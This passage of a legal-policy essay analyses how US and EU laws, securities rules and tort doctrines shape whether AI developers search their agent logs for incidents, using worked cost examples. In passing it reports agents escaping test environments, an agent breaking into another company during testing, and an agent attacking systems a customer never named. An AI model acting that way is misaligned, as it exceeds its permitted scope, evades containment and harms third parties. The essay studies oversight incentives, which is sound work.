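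SB 53's provisions on safety frameworks are the closest the law comes to requiring developers to search for hazards. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they identify incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking it. These provisions require a developer to search only as much as its framework promises, so one that promised to check a sample of transcripts could leave most of them unread.

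SB 53 protects staff who assess catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the company itself has no duty to report such a danger and that the protection covers only catastrophic risks. An engineer who suspects that the logs show an ordinary break-in may therefore not be protected.

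New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither takes effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it the following March, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. Hochul's office said the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident occurred, which could reward a developer for leaving its investigation unfinished.

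Hochul's signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party has modified the model. This is reasonable because the developer may have no access to that party's logs, but it should not excuse a developer for failing to read its own logs.

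Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, sets a 72-hour deadline (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). From 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York do not (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a promised search, but would be checking against a framework the developer wrote.

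### Federal bills and preemption

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one, but as of December 2 it had passed no comprehensive AI legislation, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

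Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the leading bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It counts theft of model weights and loss of control as reportable incidents even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could still argue that an agent using an open connection was never out of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, and the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

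PRIA's unofficial summary, *FRONTIER Act*, describes a confidential reporting channel and broad immunity from lawsuits for the organizations that would verify developers' safety. It lists no such immunity for the developers. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is now reworking the bill to preempt only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting.

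Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, defines reportable incidents in a way that excludes the event that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require reports within 15 days, but only of incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" that involve systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Under the bill's definition, a developer would have no duty to report even the most serious incident that occurred during its testing.

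### Europe's duties to test and report

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to reduce serious risks. They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

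A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so here too a developer that doesn't read its logs delays its duty to report. But the code also calls for developers to look for incidents, for example by making it easy for users to report them and by checking news and research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

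The Commission must protect the confidential information it receives, but that duty does not keep a developer's own records secret in a lawsuit. The Commission can also fine developers that fail to assess risks, which would give them a reason to read their logs.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Incidents causing death, injury or catastrophe, and dangerous deception by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation |
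| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | In force | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
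| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Not law | Similar to California, but theft of weights and loss of control count without injury | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |

### What investors must be told

A publicly traded developer also has duties to investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. But the rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. If a developer's agent breaks into another company, the developer may not have to disclose the break-in, even though the victim might.

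Investors can sue over misleading statements. The main antifraud rule requires them to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, which favors a developer that hasn't read its logs. The U.S. Supreme Court also held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate this rule. But a company is liable for a material misstatement in documents used to sell newly registered shares even if it did not know the statement was false. A developer preparing to sell shares therefore has a good reason to search for hazards before it describes its safety record.

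Staying silent about a known flaw can be expensive, as a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported the flaw in October. In the meantime, Alphabet told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Google could not confirm which users the flaw had affected because it had kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, which it said was to protect privacy.

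### How a developer's tests affect a negligence claim

None of these reporting laws stops a victim from suing for negligence. Courts often judge negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under it, a defendant was negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

Suppose a developer's tests show that agents escape their test environment once in 20,000 runs, and it plans another 100,000 runs, so it should expect five escapes. If each does $400,000 of harm, the expected total is $2 million, and skipping a $500,000 monitoring system that would prevent the escapes looks careless. A developer that had never measured the rate might say it had assumed one escape in ten million runs, which would put the expected harm at $4,000. The victim would answer that a reasonable developer would have measured the rate, but this argument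 for constructive knowledge is harder to win than one based on the developer's own figures.

As with other products, a clean test result can help the developer's defense, but a record showing that the developer knew of a problem and didn't fix it could support punitive damages. A published safety framework can also help or hurt the developer, since a jury may compare what the developer did with what it promised.

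Another obstacle for victims of a break-in is that many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. A company that spent a month investigating an intrusion, but suffered no injury or physical damage, might recover nothing even if it had the full transcript.

### The developer's choice in numbers

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its unread logs contain evidence of a serious break-in. If there was one, it has already done $20 million of harm, and the underlying fault will cause another $40 million unless the developer repairs it for $5 million. To find the fault, the developer must search the logs, which costs $2 million. The expected cost to society is $18 million if the developer leaves the logs unread (0.3 × (20 + 40)) and $9.5 million if it searches them (2 + 0.3 × (5 + 20)).

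To win compensation, a victim has to trace the break-in to the developer and prove carelessness. Suppose that if the developer doesn't read its logs, victims have a 40% chance of tracing the break-in and then a 75% chance of proving carelessness, so they win 30% of the time. If the developer searches the logs and tells victims what it found, they are certain to trace the break-in and have a 90% chance of proving carelessness.

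The developer then expects to pay $5.4 million if it leaves the logs unread (0.3 × 0.3 × 60) and $8.9 million if it searches them (2 + 0.3 × (5 + 0.9 × 20)). It is $3.5 million better off not searching, although the search would save society $8.5 million.

Deleting the logs would cost the developer even less, an expected $1.8 million if deletion cut the victims' chance of winning to 10%. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but before then the company can usually delete old data on a routine schedule. A duty to search would therefore need to come with a duty to keep the logs. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years the information they redact from published documents, but it has no equivalent rule for agents' logs.

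A fine for not searching would have to exceed $3.5 million, even if the developer were certain to be caught. If the New York and Illinois fines applied to a failure to search, their maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one would be too low. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine could exceed $3.5 million by the fourth day.

### Making developers look

In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) proposes a duty to test models for unexpected abilities, including the ability to act on their own. Arnold worries that courts will treat harm from such abilities as unforeseeable and leave victims uncompensated. Arnold also recommends duties to monitor, report and respond to harm after a model's release. These post-release duties would not cover agent logs from tests of an unreleased model, so the duty to test would have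 to include reading those logs.

Arnold wants the law to hold a person or company liable when a model acts without human oversight. A court could go further and impute knowledge, treating a developer that ignored its logs as if it had read them. In the example, that would raise the chance of proving carelessness from 75% to 90%, but victims would still have only a 40% chance of tracing the break-in. Leaving the logs unread would cost the developer about $6.5 million, less than searching them would, so it still would not search. If the imputed knowledge also led to punitive damages that doubled the award, not searching would cost $13 million, and the developer would search.

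That would be harsh on a developer that had reasonably relied on samples. It would also leave courts to decide how thorough a search must be. A developer could satisfy a badly written rule with a keyword filter that finds nothing. Even Anthropic's serious first search missed an intrusion. Arnold would let an expert agency set and update the standards, which seems more sensible than leaving them to juries.

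*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also supports strict liability in model bills it published in 2026. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, which removes one advantage of having no incriminating records. In the example, leaving the logs unread would cost the developer $7.2 million and searching them $9.5 million. The gap shrinks to $2.3 million but remains because victims still have to find out whose model was responsible. The developer would search only if victims had a better than 53% chance of identifying the model.

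Weil also wants punitive damages that reflect the disasters an incident could have led to, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. No company could pay for the worst AI disasters afterward, so Weil would charge for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose this multiplied every award in the example by six. Not searching would cost $43.2 million and searching $39.5 million, so the developer would search. But if $40 million of the harm had already happened and $20 million lay ahead, searching would cost $75.5 million. The proposal encourages developers to search early, but gives those that have waited too long a strong reason to keep waiting.

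Critics of strict liability argue that it would discourage useful models along with dangerous ones, and that smaller developers might not be able to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance, which Weil favors, could lead developers to read their logs if insurers refused to cover those that didn't. Insurers have had trouble obtaining written findings after ordinary data breaches, so they would need a contractual right to see the results of these log reviews.

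### Protection for developers that meet a standard

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private organizations licensed by the government certify AI developers that choose to meet their safety standards. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball considers tort law too unpredictable to set technical standards for AI.

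The safe harbor would not cover harm from a model acting outside its developer's control. If an agent broke into a company on its own, the developer's costs would be the same as under negligence law, so the safe harbor would give the developer no reason to search for such behavior. The certifying organization could require a search as a condition of certification. A developer would also have an incentive to describe an ambiguous incident as misuse, because the classification would determine whether the victim had a claim. For example, a customer might ask an agent to find security weaknesses, and the agent might attack a system the customer never mentioned.

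Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), want outside auditors with access to confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. One possible inducement is legal protection for developers that pass the audit. If the developer in the example owed nothing for past harm after an audited search and repair, searching would cost it $3.5 million, less than the $5.4 million it expects to pay if it does nothing.

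Smaller concessions might not work. Halving what the developer owes for past harm would reduce the cost of searching only to $6.2 million. For the developer to decide to search, the expected payment to past victims if the logs do contain a break-in would have to fall from $18 million to about $6.3 million. Unless taxpayers made up the difference, those victims would lose nearly two-thirds of their compensation to prevent $40 million of harm to others.

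An auditor who wants to be hired again has an incentive to please the developer paying for the audit. Illinois requires conflict-of-interest checks, and the FRONTIER Act would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but neither measure fully removes this incentive.

### The Illinois bill that offered immunity

Before Illinois enacted SB 315, its legislature considered a very different bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. Developers that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would not have been protected.

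Reports that the bill exchanged safety documents for immunity are therefore broadly right, although they can make the immunity sound absolute. It did not cover recklessness. A developer that never read its logs could say it had been careless at worst, which the bill protected, whereas one that found a dangerous fault and did nothing might be reckless. The bill would have removed most of the legal reason to read the logs, while keeping the penalty for knowing about a fault and failing to act.

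The bill also excused a developer from publishing either document if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The word "reasonably" provides some protection, but a developer that tested less would have fewer reasons to foresee a difference. The bill did not cover smaller harms, so a developer could have faced an ordinary claim for a $60 million break-in but been immune from a claim for a $2 billion one.

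OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444 as part of a consistent approach to safety across states. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic instead backed a bill requiring audits and incident reports. SB 3444 never left the Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)).

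### Confidential reports on the aviation model

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a license over an inadvertent violation that the pilot reported within ten days, as long as it involved no crime or accident.

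This system mostly encourages people to report what they already know. Pilots don't have to search a year of records to learn that they descended to the wrong altitude. A voluntary FAA program is a closer parallel to the unread logs. Airlines in the program routinely analyze flight recorder data to find unsafe patterns, such as overly fast landing approaches. The FAA has agreed not to use this data to penalize airlines or crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

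A confidential reporting system for AI could let developers send findings from their logs to an independent body without risking a fine. The reports would help other developers check for the same fault. In the example, if the developer reported confidentially and past victims' chance of winning their claims stayed at 30%, searching would cost $5.3 million, compared with $5.4 million for not searching.

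But the figure assumes that nobody tells the victims. Passengers on a plane that flew too low and landed safely usually need no warning, but a hacked company's stolen passwords may still be in circulation. If the developer had to warn that company, the company's chance of winning a lawsuit would rise again, and the developer would lose most of the legal benefit of confidentiality. It would be better to require the warning and limit damages openly than to protect the developer by keeping victims ignorant.

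A court might also order the disclosure of a report that a developer gave a regulator in confidence. Federal judges have disagreed about whether people suing over a plane crash can obtain reports that crews made under a similar airline program. A developer's lawyers would probably want a statute to settle the question before they advised the developer to rely on the system.

| Rule | Leave logs unread | Search, repair and report | Effect on recording and telling | What past victims lose |
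|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with a duty to report discoveries | $5.4 million | $8.9 million | Requires reports of some discoveries, so discourages definite conclusions | Nothing |
| Strict liability | $7.2 million | $9.5 million | Less reason to avoid records of carelessness | Nothing |
| Imputed knowledge and doubled damages | $13 million | $8.9 million | Encourages a record of the search | Nothing |
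| Ball's safe harbor | $5.4 million | $8.9 million | Encourages calling an incident misuse | Claims over customers' misuse |
| Full protection after an audited search | $5.4 million | $3.5 million | Encourages both | All compensation |
| Confidential reporting | $5.4 million | $5.3 million | Encourages reports to the independent body | A warning, and most of their chance of winning |
| SB 3444, if the harm were large enough | $0 | $3.5 million | Requires published summaries but discourages records of ignored warnings | Claims for negligence |

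The amounts are what the developer expects to pay. The SB 3444 row assumes that the developer is not reckless and that the search and repair cost the same even though the disaster is much larger.

### Whether developers need a legal reason to look

One objection is that developers already have plenty of reasons to test. Business customers don't want an agent that attacks other companies, and many researchers join AI companies because they want to study dangerous behavior. Tests also show developers how to make a model more capable. In the example, these benefits would outweigh the legal cost of searching if they were worth more than $3.5 million, and a single large customer could be worth more than that. No American law clearly required Anthropic's second, much larger search of its transcripts, which suggests that such motives can be strong.

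The objection is most convincing for tests whose results customers can see. A buyer can compare how well two models write software, but usually can't tell whether their developers have searched last year's logs. Competition may even discourage the search, because a developer that finds a break-in might have to pause training. If the pause would cost $50 million, the 30% chance of finding a break-in adds $15 million to the expected cost of searching, which is more than four times the legal disadvantage. Requiring every large developer to search its logs would at least expose rivals to the same risk.
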